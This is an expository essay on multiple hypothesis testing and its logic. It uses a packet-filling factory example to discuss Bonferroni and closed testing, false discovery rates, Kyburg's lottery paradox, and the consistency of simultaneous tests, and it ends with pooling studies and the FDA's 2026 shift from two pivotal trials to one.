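A claim can be improbable even if it was fixed in advance. At the earlier base rate of 10%, a machine whose null hypothesis is rejected has a 0.64 probability of overfilling. The probability that two such machines are both overfilling is 0.64 × 0.64, or about 0.41. The joint verdict is therefore probably false, even though the rule that produced it has an error rate of at most 5%.

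### Correcting the separate verdicts

If the manager wants to join all 20 verdicts, she can make each test stricter. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection among the hypotheses she tests. The Bonferroni method keeps this rate at or below 5% by dividing the 5% equally among the 20 tests, so each has a level of 0.25%. This works however the tests depend on one another, because of the rule about sums.

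With 25 packets per machine, the power against a mean of 505 g falls from 0.80 to 0.38. She would need 54 packets per machine to restore it to 0.80. Dividing the error rate in the same way for intervals widens 504 ± 3.92 g to 504 ± 6.05 g.

Closed testing loses less power than Bonferroni's method. Suppose the manager tests two machines and gets p-values of 0.02 and 0.04. Bonferroni's cut-off is 0.025, so she can reject only the first null hypothesis. With closed testing, she first tests the hypothesis that both machines work properly, and rejects it because the smaller p-value is below 0.025. She may then test each machine at the full 5%, and she rejects both null hypotheses. If both machines work properly, she can make a false rejection only after wrongly rejecting the joint hypothesis, which happens at most 5% of the time. If only one works properly, only the test of that machine can produce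 a false rejection, again at most 5% of the time. Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, note that every method that controls the familywise error rate is a special case of closed testing.

Not everyone agrees that the manager should make a correction. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that a correction is appropriate for a claim about a whole family of hypotheses, but not for separate claims about its members. If the manager says "at least one of these 20 machines is overfilling" because at least one test rejected, she needs a correction, since at least one test would reject 64% of the time even if all 20 machines worked properly. If she says only that machine 7 is overfilling, her error rate for that machine is 5%, however many others she tested.

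This is right about the separate claims, and it fits Neyman's long series of unrelated tests. But the manager cannot stop the factory's owner from reading her report as one statement. If he concludes from the list of rejections that all the machines on it are overfilling, he has joined whichever verdicts happened to be rejections. The manager should either apply a correction or tell him not to read the list this way.

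### A promise about a list

With thousands of hypotheses, a familywise correction leaves little power, and researchers often don't mind a few false rejections. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate, which is the average proportion of rejections that are false, counted as zero when there are no rejections. Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, describes the false discovery rate as the dominant error rate for multiple testing in many scientific fields.

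To use their procedure for 20 hypotheses at 5%, a researcher orders the p-values from smallest to largest. She compares the smallest with 0.25%, the next with 0.5%, the next with 0.75%, and so on up to 5%. She finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then rejects its hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. The guarantee holds if the p-values are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence.

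The procedure is somewhat too cautious. If half of the null hypotheses are true, it keeps the false discovery rate at 2.5% instead of 5%. Goeman's improved version uses this slack and never rejects fewer hypotheses than the original. In one data set with 4,919 hypotheses, the improved version rejected 1,412 instead of 1,340.

The 5% applies to the whole list, and the error rate in part of it may be much higher. Suppose a researcher tests 100 genes. For 95 of them the effect is already well known, and the p-values are practically zero. She is curious about the other five, none of which has an effect. Her 95 easy rejections raise the limit for the next p-value to 96 × 0.05%, or 4.8%. If the p-values are independent, at least one of the five gets onto her list about 22% of the time. When one does, about 99% of the list is still correct, but a paper reporting only that gene would report a false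 finding.

Xu and colleagues describe procedures that allow more freedom by giving the researcher several lists of rejected hypotheses instead of one. She may choose any of them after seeing the data. The proportion of false rejections in the worst list is at most 5% on average, so the guarantee covers whichever list she chooses. For the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, though, the constructions they studied gave no useful freedom of this kind unless the procedure rejected every hypothesis.

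### Joining with a loss

Makinson would keep the conjunction rule but treat it as "lossy", like a method of compressing digital images. Each time a person joins two statements, the probability of error may grow, but never by more than the sum rule allows. She can therefore use the conjunction rule in moderation if her premises are much more probable than her conclusion needs to be.

Someone who wants a joint error of at most 5% can join ten premises with an error rate of 0.5% each, but only one with an error rate of 5%. Makinson's rule uses the same arithmetic as Bonferroni's, but a researcher who uses Bonferroni has to know in advance how many claims she will make, while a reader can apply Makinson's rule later if the report gives the separate error rates.

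Makinson also explains why he trusts the conjunction rule more than the rule that a conclusion still holds when any premise is added. Learning that Tweety is a penguin lowers the probability that Tweety flies from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Joining two highly probable statements cannot cause such a drop. If each has a probability of 0.95, the probability of both is at least 0.90.

He rejects some more permissive ways of saving the rule. Computer scientists have sometimes treated a statement as certain once they accept it, until something goes wrong. This is convenient, but it leads back to the lottery paradox. On a more mathematical proposal, the rule is sound because a conclusion can be as probable as we like if its premises are probable enough. This also leads back to the paradox, because the lottery player has a fixed threshold and her premises are never probable enough to make the conclusion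 meet it.

### Giving up the rule

Kyburg responded by abandoning the conjunction rule as a general principle, and he jokingly called the insistence on applying it in every context "conjunctivitis". In Kyburg (2013), *Knowledge and Uncertainty*, he described two collections of accepted statements, one of evidence, such as measured lengths, and one of practical certainties, which a person takes for granted when making decisions. She accepts a statement as a practical certainty only if it is probable enough given the evidence.

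"A and B" has to pass the same test as any other statement. In the lottery with 1,000 tickets and a threshold of 0.99, the player may accept that all of any given nine tickets will lose, but not that all of any given ten will. She never has to accept that all 1,000 will lose. She may still draw conclusions from a single accepted statement, because whatever follows from it is at least as probable as the statement. To use an argument with two premises, she must be able to accept the premises together.

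Kyburg allowed some verdicts to be joined by setting a stricter standard for evidence than for practical certainty. If practical certainty requires a probability of *p*, he proposed that evidence should require √*p*, which is about 0.975 when *p* = 0.95. Two independent pieces of evidence then have a joint probability of at least 0.95, so a researcher can use them together. Three may have a joint probability of only 0.926, so she cannot count on using three together.

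The value of *p* depends on what is at stake. In Kyburg's example, Sam and Sally each have $100 and no change, so the longest odds at which they can bet are 99 to 1. They can therefore treat a probability above 0.99 as certainty. *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) warns against betting at 1,000 to 1 based on a statistical statement accepted at only 0.99.

### The case for keeping the rule

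According to Douven, most philosophers came to think that Kyburg's solution gave up too much, and tried to replace the Lockean thesis instead. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* gives one reason, warning that without the conjunction rule, a person's conclusions may depend too much on how she phrases things.

At a standard of 95%, the manager may assert that the mean is at least 500.71 g, and she may also assert that it is at most 507.29 g. But she may not assert that it is between these limits, because that statement has an error rate of 10%. Anyone who hears the first two statements will take her to have made the third. Kyburg could reply that she should attach an error rate to every statement, and that the listener should check before combining them. That is correct, but people who draw conclusions from a report usually have to use several of its statements at once.

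Those who keep the rule have to explain why the lottery player shouldn't accept that ticket 1 will lose. The philosopher Dana Nelkin argues that it is never rational to believe something solely because it has a high statistical probability. On her view, someone who has made plans and seen the receipt for her plane ticket can rationally believe that she will be in Munich next month, although flights sometimes get cancelled. It would not be rational for her to believe that her lottery ticket will lose, even though this is more probable, because her evidence about the ticket has no causal or explanatory connection with the result of the draw.

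This resolves the paradox for the lottery but probably not for the 20 machines. The packets' weights depend on the mean of the machine that filled them, so the manager's evidence looks more like Nelkin's evidence about Munich. If she may believe each interval and join those beliefs, she has to believe that all 20 are correct, which is false 64% of the time.

Hannes Leitgeb proposes that a person should believe only what would stay probable if she learned other things that she considers possible. Suppose the lottery player learns that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2. The probability that ticket 1 loses falls from 0.999 to 0.5, so by this standard she should not have believed that it would lose. Similarly, if the manager learns that interval 1 or interval 2 is wrong, the probability that interval 1 is correct falls from 0.95 to 0.49. Whether she may believe interval 1 then depends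 on whether she is thinking about the other intervals. Leitgeb acknowledges this sensitivity to context as a drawback of his proposal.

Each solution gives something up because, as the philosopher Gerhard Schurz shows, no minimally adequate system can keep both the Lockean thesis and the conjunction rule while allowing that accepted beliefs may be false. Douven reports that philosophers are far from agreeing on which to give up. The choice is easier for tests and intervals, because a stated error rate already sets a threshold below certainty. Statisticians who use one have to limit the conjunction rule, and the sum of the separate error rates is a safe upper limit on the error rate of the joined conclusion.

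### John and the Frisbee team

The Frisbee team from the first section has accepted, at 95% each, that John is short and that he is heavy. It now wants to use both statements as premises in an argument about whether he is athletic.

Suppose 97% of people who are both short and heavy are unathletic. If the team treats its two premises as certain, the probability that John is unathletic is 0.97. This exceeds the team's 95% standard, so the team concludes that he is unathletic and doesn't invite him.

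Kyburg replaced the two premises with the evidence for them. The readings leave four possibilities, and in the other three John is much more likely to be athletic, since many short people are athletic and so are many heavy people. Let the errors of the two instruments be independent, and let the proportions of unathletic people be as follows:

| John is in fact | Probability given the readings | Proportion unathletic | Product |
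|---|---|---|---|
| Short and heavy | 0.9025 | 0.97 | 0.875 |
| Short but not heavy | 0.0475 | 0.60 | 0.0285 |
| Heavy but not short | 0.0475 | 0.60 | 0.0285 |
| Neither | 0.0025 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

The products add up to about 0.93, which is below the team's standard. The readings therefore don't support the conclusion well enough to accept it, even though each premise and the step from both premises to the conclusion were good enough.

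If the team had accepted only measurements that were 97.5% probable, as Kyburg's stricter standard for evidence requires, the total would be just above 0.95. With instruments that are right 99% of the time, it would be 0.96. The team could therefore measure John again with a better rod and scale before deciding, or watch him throw a Frisbee.

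## Checking a set of verdicts for contradictions

The Frisbee team's two statements about John were uncertain, but they could both be true. Separate tests of the same data can produce verdicts that logically cannot all be true, even if every test is sound and has the same significance level.

### Two machines on two days

Suppose the manager now weighs 25 packets from each of two machines to check for underfilling as well as overfilling. For each machine, she calculates a standardised result by subtracting 500 g from the average weight and dividing by the standard error, 2 g. She rejects the hypothesis that a machine is exact (that its mean is 500 g) if its result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

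She also tests the hypothesis that both machines are exact by squaring the two results and adding them. If both machines are exact and the results are independent, the sum exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time.

On Monday both machines average 503.6 g, so both results are 1.8. The sum of their squares is 3.24 + 3.24 = 6.48, and she rejects the hypothesis that both machines are exact. But 1.8 is below 1.96, so she cannot reject the hypothesis that the first machine is exact, or the hypothesis that the second is.

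On Tuesday machine 1 averages 504.2 g and machine 2 averages 500 g, which gives results of 2.1 and 0. She rejects the hypothesis that machine 1 is exact. The sum of the squared results is only 4.41, so she does not reject the hypothesis that both machines are exact, even though that hypothesis can be true only if machine 1 is exact.

| Hypothesis | Monday (1.8 and 1.8) | Tuesday (2.1 and 0) |
|---|---|---|
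| Machine 1 is exact | Do not reject | Reject |
| Machine 2 is exact | Do not reject | Do not reject |
| Both machines are exact | Reject | Do not reject |

If we plot the two results as a point, the joint test rejects when the point is outside a circle of radius 2.45 (the square root of 5.99), and the test of machine 1 rejects when it is outside a strip that extends 1.96 to each side of zero. The circle is wider than the strip, but it leaves out points inside the strip where both results are moderately large. Monday's point is one of these, while Tuesday's is outside the strip but inside the circle.

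Whether these verdicts contradict each other depends on what "do not reject" means. If it means "accept", the manager contradicts herself on both days. If it means "remain in doubt", Monday's verdicts are consistent, because she can conclude that at least one machine is off without being able to tell which. Tuesday's are still odd, because if she has concluded that machine 1 is off, she should also conclude that the machines are not both exact.

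She could remove the contradiction by also rejecting "both are exact" whenever she rejects exactness for either machine. But if both machines are exact, she would then wrongly reject that hypothesis about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

### The consistency conditions

Esteves, Izbicki and colleagues (2016), in *The Logical Consistency of Simultaneous Agnostic Hypothesis Tests*, list four conditions that a set of verdicts should meet. If we write them for someone who may accept a hypothesis, reject it or stay undecided, they are:

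- **Entailment** (monotonicity): if A entails B, whoever accepts A accepts B, and whoever rejects B rejects A.
- **Negation** (invertibility): whoever rejects A accepts "not A", and the reverse. It then makes no difference which of the two she calls the null hypothesis.
- **Conjunction** (intersection consonance): whoever accepts A and accepts B accepts "A and B".
- **Disjunction** (union consonance): whoever rejects A and rejects B rejects "A or B".

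Kyburg gave up the conjunction condition. The manager violates it on Monday if she treats unrejected hypotheses as accepted. On Tuesday she violates the entailment condition.

Such clashes occur with real data. Izbicki and Esteves (2015), in *Logical consistency in simultaneous statistical test procedures*, describe a study of a gene that may contribute to methamphetamine use disorder, with 188 patients and 105 controls. Each person carries two copies of the gene, each either version A or version B. If the patients and controls have the same proportions of AA, AB and BB, they must also have the same proportion of version A. The p-value was 0.152 for the hypothesis of equal AA, AB and BB proportions and 0.069 for equal proportions of version A. At a level of 10%, a researcher would conclude that the groups differ in how common version A is, but not that they differ in their proportions of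 AA, AB and BB.

Using Bayes factors instead does not help here. With a uniform prior, the data favour equal combinations by a factor of 6.63, but also favour *unequal* proportions of version A by a factor of about 3.6.

### Schervish's result

The clash can also arise with a single quantity. In *P Values*, Schervish (1996) mentions an American discrimination case in which the plaintiff's statistical expert tried to explain to a judge why a one-sided test (p = 0.037) was better than a two-sided test (p = 0.074). At the 5% level, the one-sided test rejects the hypothesis that a difference is zero or less, while the two-sided test does not reject the hypothesis that it is exactly zero.

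Some statisticians think that one-sided and two-sided hypotheses are too different to compare. Schervish answered that a hypothesis about a range of values connects them, since a range can shrink to a point or extend to infinity, and the p-value changes smoothly as it does. He then found the same trouble between two ranges. Converted to packets, his example is an average of 504.36 g with a standard error of 2 g. The p-value for a range adds two tail probabilities, one measured from each end:

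| Hypothesis | Distance from the average to each end, in standard errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The mean is between 499 g and 501 g | 1.68 and 2.68 | 0.0465 + 0.0037 = 0.0502 |
| The mean is between 498.36 g and 501.04 g | 1.66 and 3.00 | 0.0485 + 0.0013 = 0.0498 |

The wider range contains the narrower one, but the manager would reject the wider one at the 5% level and not the narrower one. The test with the best power has this defect because it accounts for both ends of the range. If the range is wide and the true mean is at its upper end, the average will hardly ever fall low enough to cause rejection on the lower side. The test can then use nearly all its 5% on the upper side and place the cut-off closer to the edge of the range.

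Schervish concluded that a p-value does not measure how strongly the data support a hypothesis. When one hypothesis's range of parameter values contains another's, any support for the narrower range is also support for the wider one. A measure of support should therefore never be lower for the wider range, but a p-value can be.

Greenland accepts the example but blames the criterion used to derive the test, which maximises power over many samples and puts no constraint on the p-values from a single sample. If the manager wants to describe the data, she can assign each range the highest two-sided p-value of any mean in it, which Martin calls the range's possibility. This gives 0.093 for the narrower range and 0.097 for the wider one, so the wider range correctly gets the higher value. Schervish had considered this repair and thought it of little use, because every range that contains the observed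 average gets the value 1. Greenland considers that result correct, because he takes the number to measure how compatible a hypothesis is with the data, which is weaker than how much the data support it.

The repair reduces power if the manager also uses the number to reject hypotheses, from 80% to 71% by Greenland's figures. He considers this loss acceptable because the two p-values never differ by more than a factor of two, which is as much information as a single coin toss.

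### Cut-offs on posterior probability

A Bayesian might accept any hypothesis with a posterior probability above one cut-off, reject any below a lower cut-off, and stay undecided in between. This rule always meets the entailment condition, because a hypothesis is never more probable than one it entails. With suitable cut-offs, such as 0.95 and 0.05, it also meets the negation condition.

It can fail the other two. *Logical coherence in Bayesian simultaneous three-way hypothesis tests* (Reimann, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.3 in which the rule gives consistent verdicts. Suppose a fault has exactly one of four possible causes, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. An engineer who follows the rule accepts every hypothesis that includes both likely causes, rejects every one that includes neither, and stays undecided about the rest.

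If the four probabilities are 0.25 each, however, she rejects each cause but accepts that one of them is responsible. This is the lottery paradox with four tickets. Reimann and colleagues prove that if the unknown quantity has at least three possible values, any cut-offs she chooses will give inconsistent verdicts for some probabilities.

Stricter cut-offs don't solve the problem, just as a higher threshold doesn't solve it in the lottery. Stern, Esteves and colleagues (2019) show in *Logically-consistent hypothesis testing and the hexagon of oppositions* that the problem returns whenever a certainty can be divided into enough improbable parts.

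### Why two verdicts are not enough

Izbicki and Esteves prove that a test that only accepts or rejects can meet all four conditions if the researcher computes a single best estimate, accepts every hypothesis that includes it and rejects all the others. No other kind of accept-or-reject test meets even three of the conditions.

To see why, suppose a quantity has finitely many possible values, and for each one the researcher must accept either that it is the true value or that it is not. She cannot rule out every value, since that would leave none, or accept two different values as the true one. She therefore accepts exactly one, and the entailment condition determines her verdicts on all other hypotheses about the quantity.

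If the manager followed this rule with an average of 504 g, she would assert that the mean is exactly 504 g. Her verdicts would be consistent, but she would reject a true hypothesis of the form "the mean is exactly *m*" almost every time. A set of verdicts can therefore be logically consistent without being likely to be true.

### Verdicts from one joint region

The way out is to allow a third verdict and to take every verdict from one joint confidence region, a set of combinations of values that contains the true combination at a stated rate. The rule has three parts:

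- Reject a hypothesis if it is false at every point of the region.
- Accept a hypothesis if it is true at every point of the region.
- Otherwise, stay undecided.

For the two machines, the 95% region is a disc centered on the pair of observed averages, with a radius of 2.45 standard errors, or 4.9 g. A disc constructed this way contains the true pair of means 95% of the time.

Verdicts that come from one region cannot contradict each other. If A entails B and the whole region lies within A, it also lies within B. A region that lies within both A and B lies within "A and B", and one that lies wholly outside both lies outside "A or B". Lying within A is the same as lying outside "not A". Esteves and colleagues also show the converse, that any set of three-way verdicts that meets the conditions comes from some region. In the simplest cases, that region is the conjunction of everything the researcher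 accepts.

The verdicts are also all correct whenever the region contains the true pair of means, because an accepted hypothesis is true at every point of the region and a rejected one is false at every point. The region misses the true pair 5% of the time, so the chance of any wrong verdict is at most 5%. Izbicki, Cabezas and colleagues (2023) point out in *REACT to NHST* that this limit covers false acceptances as well as false rejections, however many hypotheses the researcher tests. It holds even for hypotheses she thinks of after seeing the data. With separate intervals for 20 machines, by contrast, the manager had a 64% chance of at least one error.

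#### What the region can and cannot settle

Monday's disc is centred on 503.6 g for both machines. The point where both means are 500 g is 5.1 g from the centre, which is outside the disc, so the manager rejects the hypothesis that both machines are exact. The disc includes some points where machine 1 is exact and others where machine 2 is, so she stays undecided about each machine. These verdicts are the same as Monday's old ones, except that "undecided" replaces "do not reject".

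On Tuesday, the disc is centred on 504.2 g for machine 1 and 500 g for machine 2. It includes points where machine 1 has a mean of 500 g, since the nearest of these is 4.2 g from the centre. She therefore can't reject the hypothesis that machine 1 is exact, though she could with a separate test. To reject it, she would now need an average above 504.9 g instead of 503.92 g. She can still accept that neither machine has a mean below 495 g, and reject the hypothesis that machine 2 overfills by 5 g or more.

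As with a single interval, she can never accept that a machine is exact, only that its mean lies in a range such as 499 g to 501 g. In general, according to *Confirming the Null*, a confidence region can confirm a hypothesis only if the hypothesis includes every value within some distance of at least one of its points.

Izbicki and colleagues make such a range part of their method. They illustrate it with dementia questionnaire scores, treating two groups as equivalent unless someone could use the scores to tell their members apart at least 80% of the time. With enough participants, they accept that healthy people and people with mild cognitive impairment are equivalent in this sense, reject equivalence for healthy people and Alzheimer's patients, and stay undecided about the two groups of patients. They base these verdicts on a separate interval for each pair, but acknowledge that their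 full method requires one region for all three.

#### The price

Izbicki and colleagues present it as an advantage that the method needs no correction for multiple tests. Nobody has to adjust a significance level, but the correction is already built into the region, which has to be larger the more quantities it covers.

The shape matters too. Instead of a disc, the manager could use a square, made of one interval per machine, with each interval wide enough for all of them to be correct together 95% of the time. For two machines, this means ±4.5 g. Suppose that one machine has a mean of 505 g. Her chance of rejecting the hypothesis that this machine is exact is:

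| Method | 2 machines | 20 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests at 5% | 71% | 71% |
| One interval per machine, all correct together 95% of the time | 60% | 30% |
| Round region (a disc, or its equivalent for 20 machines) | 52% | 0.1% |

For 20 machines, the round region extends 11.2 g in every direction, so it is nearly useless for finding one faulty machine. But it is better at finding small faults spread over many machines. On Monday, for example, the disc settled whether both machines were exact, while the square would have left her undecided. She should choose the shape before she sees the data, based on the questions she most wants to answer. Izbicki and colleagues likewise advise leaving out of the region any quantity the researcher does not want to test.

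### Closed testing

The manager could also keep ordinary tests and add a rule about the order of rejections. The general rule of closed testing, which she has already applied to a pair of p-values, is to reject a hypothesis only if its own test rejects it and so do the tests of all the hypotheses in the family that entail it. The family has to include every conjunction of its members.

If both machines are exact on Tuesday, then machine 1 is exact. The joint test does not reject that both are exact, so she cannot consistently reject that machine 1 is. Her verdicts now satisfy the entailment condition.

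Closed testing can reject more hypotheses than the disc does. With results of 2.2 and 2.0, it lets her conclude that neither machine is exact, while the disc would leave her undecided about each. Unlike the disc, though, closed testing never leads her to accept a hypothesis, and it gives no verdict on hypotheses outside the family she chose.

Izbicki and Esteves report that an analyst who already controls the familywise error rate can meet the entailment condition without raising that rate or losing any rejections. If she rejects B, and A entails B, she can also reject A. The added rejection is an error only if A is true, in which case B is also true and rejecting B was already an error. Tuesday's clash arose because the three separate tests had a familywise error rate of about 10%.

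On Monday, closed testing still rejects the hypothesis that both machines are exact, but it rejects neither separate hypothesis. A closed procedure is consonant if, whenever it rejects a conjunction, it also rejects at least one of the hypotheses in it. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *Large-scale simultaneous inference under dependence* that using Bonferroni's method for the joint test gives a consonant procedure. The manager would then reject "both are exact" only if one of the p-values were at most 0.025. Monday's p-values are both 0.072, so she would reject nothing.

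That removes the awkward verdict by discarding what she learned from Monday's rejection, that at least one machine is off. Closed testing uses such rejections to limit the number of errors in any list, as Tian and colleagues explain. If she lists both machines as faulty, she can add that at most one entry is wrong, and such statements hold for all lists at once, at least 95% of the time. For an engineer who is about to inspect both machines anyway, this is more useful than a set of non-rejections.

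### Whether tests need to be consistent

Many statisticians would reply that Neyman and Pearson never offered tests as a logic of belief. Neyman interpreted a rejection as a decision to act. The manager might reset a machine when its own test rejects, and call an engineer to examine the whole line when the joint test rejects. On Monday she calls the engineer and resets nothing, and on Tuesday she resets machine 1 and does not call the engineer. Her actions on each day are compatible, and each rule still has the error rate she chose for it.

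Someone who takes this view has no reason to give up power for the sake of consistency. Gerhard Hommel and Frank Bretz, whom Izbicki and Esteves quote, disagree. They write that "power is not everything" because verdicts should also be logical and easy to explain to non-statisticians. Izbicki and Esteves allow that how appealing the conditions are depends on whether one treats a non-rejection as acceptance.

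The entailment condition is the hardest to dismiss because it concerns rejections, which nearly everyone treats as conclusions. If the manager tells the owner that machine 1 is off, the owner will infer that the machines are not both exact, whatever the joint test found. That inference is justified, and its risk of error is that of the test of machine 1. But if her report also lists "both machines are exact" among the hypotheses that the data did not contradict, he may rely on that line instead, even though it contradicts her finding about machine 1.

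The judge in the discrimination case was in a similar position. Schervish considered the suggestion that each p-value has its own scale, which compares different data sets for one fixed hypothesis. He replied that this did not help a court with two hypotheses and only one data set.

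## Pooling several studies of one hypothesis

Unlike the judge in the discrimination case, who had two hypotheses and one data set, researchers often have several studies of one hypothesis, such as "this drug has no effect". Even if each study used a sound test, a reader who knows only the verdicts is missing most of what the studies found.

### Counting votes

Many readers sum up a set of studies by counting how many were significant. In 1980 the statisticians Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin showed that this method fails when the studies are small.

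Suppose a machine overfills by 5 g. Ten inspectors each weigh eight packets from it and test the hypothesis of 500 g at the 5% level, looking for departures in either direction. With so few packets, each test has a power of about 0.3, so usually about three inspectors reject. The probability that a majority do is

$$P(\text{at least 6 of 10 reject}) = \sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.3^k \, 0.7^{10-k} \approx 0.05$$

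Adding inspectors makes it less likely that a majority will reject. With fifty, the probability falls to about 0.1%, because the proportion who reject settles near 30%. Yet a single test on all 80 packets weighed by the first ten inspectors has a power above 0.99.

A reader who has only the verdicts can do better by asking how many rejections would occur by chance. If the machine is exact, three or more of the ten inspectors reject only about 1.2% of the time, so three rejections are good evidence that it is not exact. If the machine overfills by 5 g, this method detects it about 60% of the time, compared with about 97% for a pooled test at the same 1.2% level. The count is weaker because it leaves out how far each average was from the cut-off.

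### One significant result and one that is not

Readers make a similar mistake when they compare two studies. In 2006 Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern gave the example of two independent studies with estimates of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is significant and the second is not, so it is tempting to conclude that the studies disagree. To find out, we have to test the difference between them, which has a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14:

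| | Estimate | Standard error | Standard errors from zero | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 25 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.012 |
| Second study | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| Difference between them | 15 | 14.1 | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| Average of the two | 17.5 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 0.013 |

The difference between the two studies' estimates is well within what chance would produce. Their average is almost as many standard errors from zero as the first estimate was, so the second study hardly weakened the case against "no effect".

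Two studies often reach different verdicts even when they measure the same effect. If each has a power of 0.80, one rejects the null hypothesis and the other does not 32% of the time (2 × 0.80 × 0.20). With a power of 0.50, this happens half the time.

*From Signal to Certainty* (Cazzola, Stolz and colleagues, 2026) describes two parallel trials of itepekimab, an antibody for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). In the first trial, patients on the drug had 27% fewer flare-ups than patients on placebo. The second found no significant effect. Cazzola and colleagues treat this as a failure to replicate. They may be right, but the two verdicts do not establish that the results conflict. To determine that, we would need to compare the two estimated reductions and their standard errors.

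### The two-trial rule

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to combine studies whenever a company asks to sell a new drug. For decades it generally required two successful pivotal trials, meaning controlled trials designed to establish whether a drug works. A trial usually counted as a success if a one-sided test at the 0.025 level rejected the hypothesis of no effect, which requires a standardised result of at least 1.96 in the drug's favour.

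A useless drug succeeds in 2.5% of trials. If two trials are independent, it succeeds in both with probability 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600.

*Beyond the Two-Trials Rule* (Held, 2023) distinguishes this error rate from a second one. A drug may work for the patients in one trial but not for those in the other. The claim that it works in both is then false, and the probability that both trials succeed is at most 2.5%. The two-trial rule is an intersection-union test, like the one the fabric buyer used.

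The rule ignores how strong each result was. Suppose two companies each run two trials of equal size. Drug A has standardised results of 2.0 and 2.0, so it passes. Drug B has 1.9 and 4.0, so it fails. To pool two such results, we add them and divide by √2, which is the standard deviation of their sum:

$$\text{A: } \frac{2.0 + 2.0}{\sqrt{2}} = 2.83 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \frac{1.9 + 4.0}{\sqrt{2}} = 4.17$$

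For a useless drug, a pooled result of 2.83 or more occurs about once in 430 attempts, and one of 4.17 or more about once in 66,000. A pooled test with the same false-positive rate as the two-trial rule has a cut-off of 3.23, so drug A would fail and drug B would pass.

However, the pooled test can pass a drug that did worse than placebo in one trial. For example, results of 4.9 and −0.3 give a pooled value of 3.25, which would pass, although patients in the second trial did slightly worse on the drug than on placebo. Held considers this unacceptable when the purpose of the second trial is to check the first. The two-trial rule excludes such cases but has less power. If each trial has a power of 90%, a drug that works passes both trials 81% of the time and the pooled test 91% of the time.

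The figure of 0.000625 also assumes that the company runs exactly two trials. If it runs ten trials of a useless drug and needs any two successes, its chance of getting them is about 2.5%. To correct for this with three trials, Held discusses requiring two successes at the stricter level of 0.0145. But then a drug with p-values of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.001 fails, even though the first two trials would have been enough if the company had planned only those.

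### The move to one trial

In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who headed its centre for biological products, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that the agency would normally require one well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence. The confirmatory evidence might come from laboratory work on how the drug acts, animal studies, trials in a related disease, or other drugs of the same class. Congress had allowed approval on this basis since 1997, but as an exception.

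Prasad and Makary accepted that, for inert substances, the two-trial rule cuts the false-positive rate from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. They argued that this reduction matters less today because companies rarely test inert substances, and because researchers can check whether a drug has the expected biological effects. They also pointed out that two badly designed trials can both mislead. The FDA may still ask for a second trial if, for example, a drug's mechanism is unclear.

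In effect, they claimed that more of the drugs that reach a pivotal trial work than in the past. We can test how much depends on this by adding a base rate, as the factory's manager did. Suppose each trial has a power of 0.90. The table gives the percentage of successful drugs that are useless:

| Requirement | If 10% of tested drugs work | If 50% of tested drugs work |
|---|---|---|
| One trial at 0.025 | 20% | 2.7% |
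| Two trials at 0.025 | 0.7% | 0.08% |
| One trial of twice the size at 0.000625 | 0.6% | 0.07% |

Berry Consultants' *The rumored shift to a one trial standard for FDA substantial evidence* makes the point behind the last row, that one trial at the stricter level protects against false positives as well as two trials at the ordinary level. The new default does not require the stricter level.

The confirmatory evidence therefore has to take the place of the second trial. A successful trial is 36 times as probable for a drug that works as for a useless one (0.90/0.025). If 10% of tested drugs work, one success raises the odds that a drug works from 1:9 to 4:1, and a second raises them to 144:1. To match the second trial, the confirmatory evidence would have to be 36 times as probable if the drug works as if it is useless. It also has to be new. If a company chose its drug because of promising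 animal studies, and those studies are why the base rate is put at 10% instead of 1%, the FDA cannot count them again after the trial.

One trial also gives less protection than two against mistakes in design, which no significance level covers. Suppose 1 trial in 100 has a hidden flaw that makes a useless drug look effective. Then about 1% of useless drugs will pass a single trial, however strict its level. With two trials whose flaws are unrelated, only about 0.12% will pass both. If the two trials share a design, and so share any flaw in it, about 1% will pass both.

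#### Critics and later guidance

Cazzola and colleagues accept single trials for drugs with large effects and a well-understood mechanism, but not for COPD, where effects are modest and patients vary widely. They cite a finding that only 19.5% of 185 single-trial approvals between 2015 and 2023 referred to supporting evidence. If that pattern continued, many drugs would in practice need only one trial significant at the 0.025 level.

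Others objected to how the agency made the change. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), the former FDA official Peter Pitts asked whom Makary and Prasad had consulted and what data they had used. In *Outrage of the Month*, Steinbrook (2026) asked whether an opinion article in a journal was official policy or the personal view of two officials.

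A more formal statement followed in June with the FDA's nonbinding draft *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The agency describes two ways to succeed with one trial. A company can combine an ordinary trial with strong confirmatory evidence, generally from controlled trials of related diseases or related drugs, or it can support a highly persuasive trial with early-phase results. The agency adds that a test at 0.025 may not limit false positives enough when a drug had a low prior probability of working. It also explains that two trials with different designs can be more persuasive than two identical ones, because they are less likely to share a flaw.

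The draft answers much of the statistical criticism but gives no figure for the stricter level. In July 2026, RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* reported a retreat from policies that, like the one-trial default, had been announced in journal articles.

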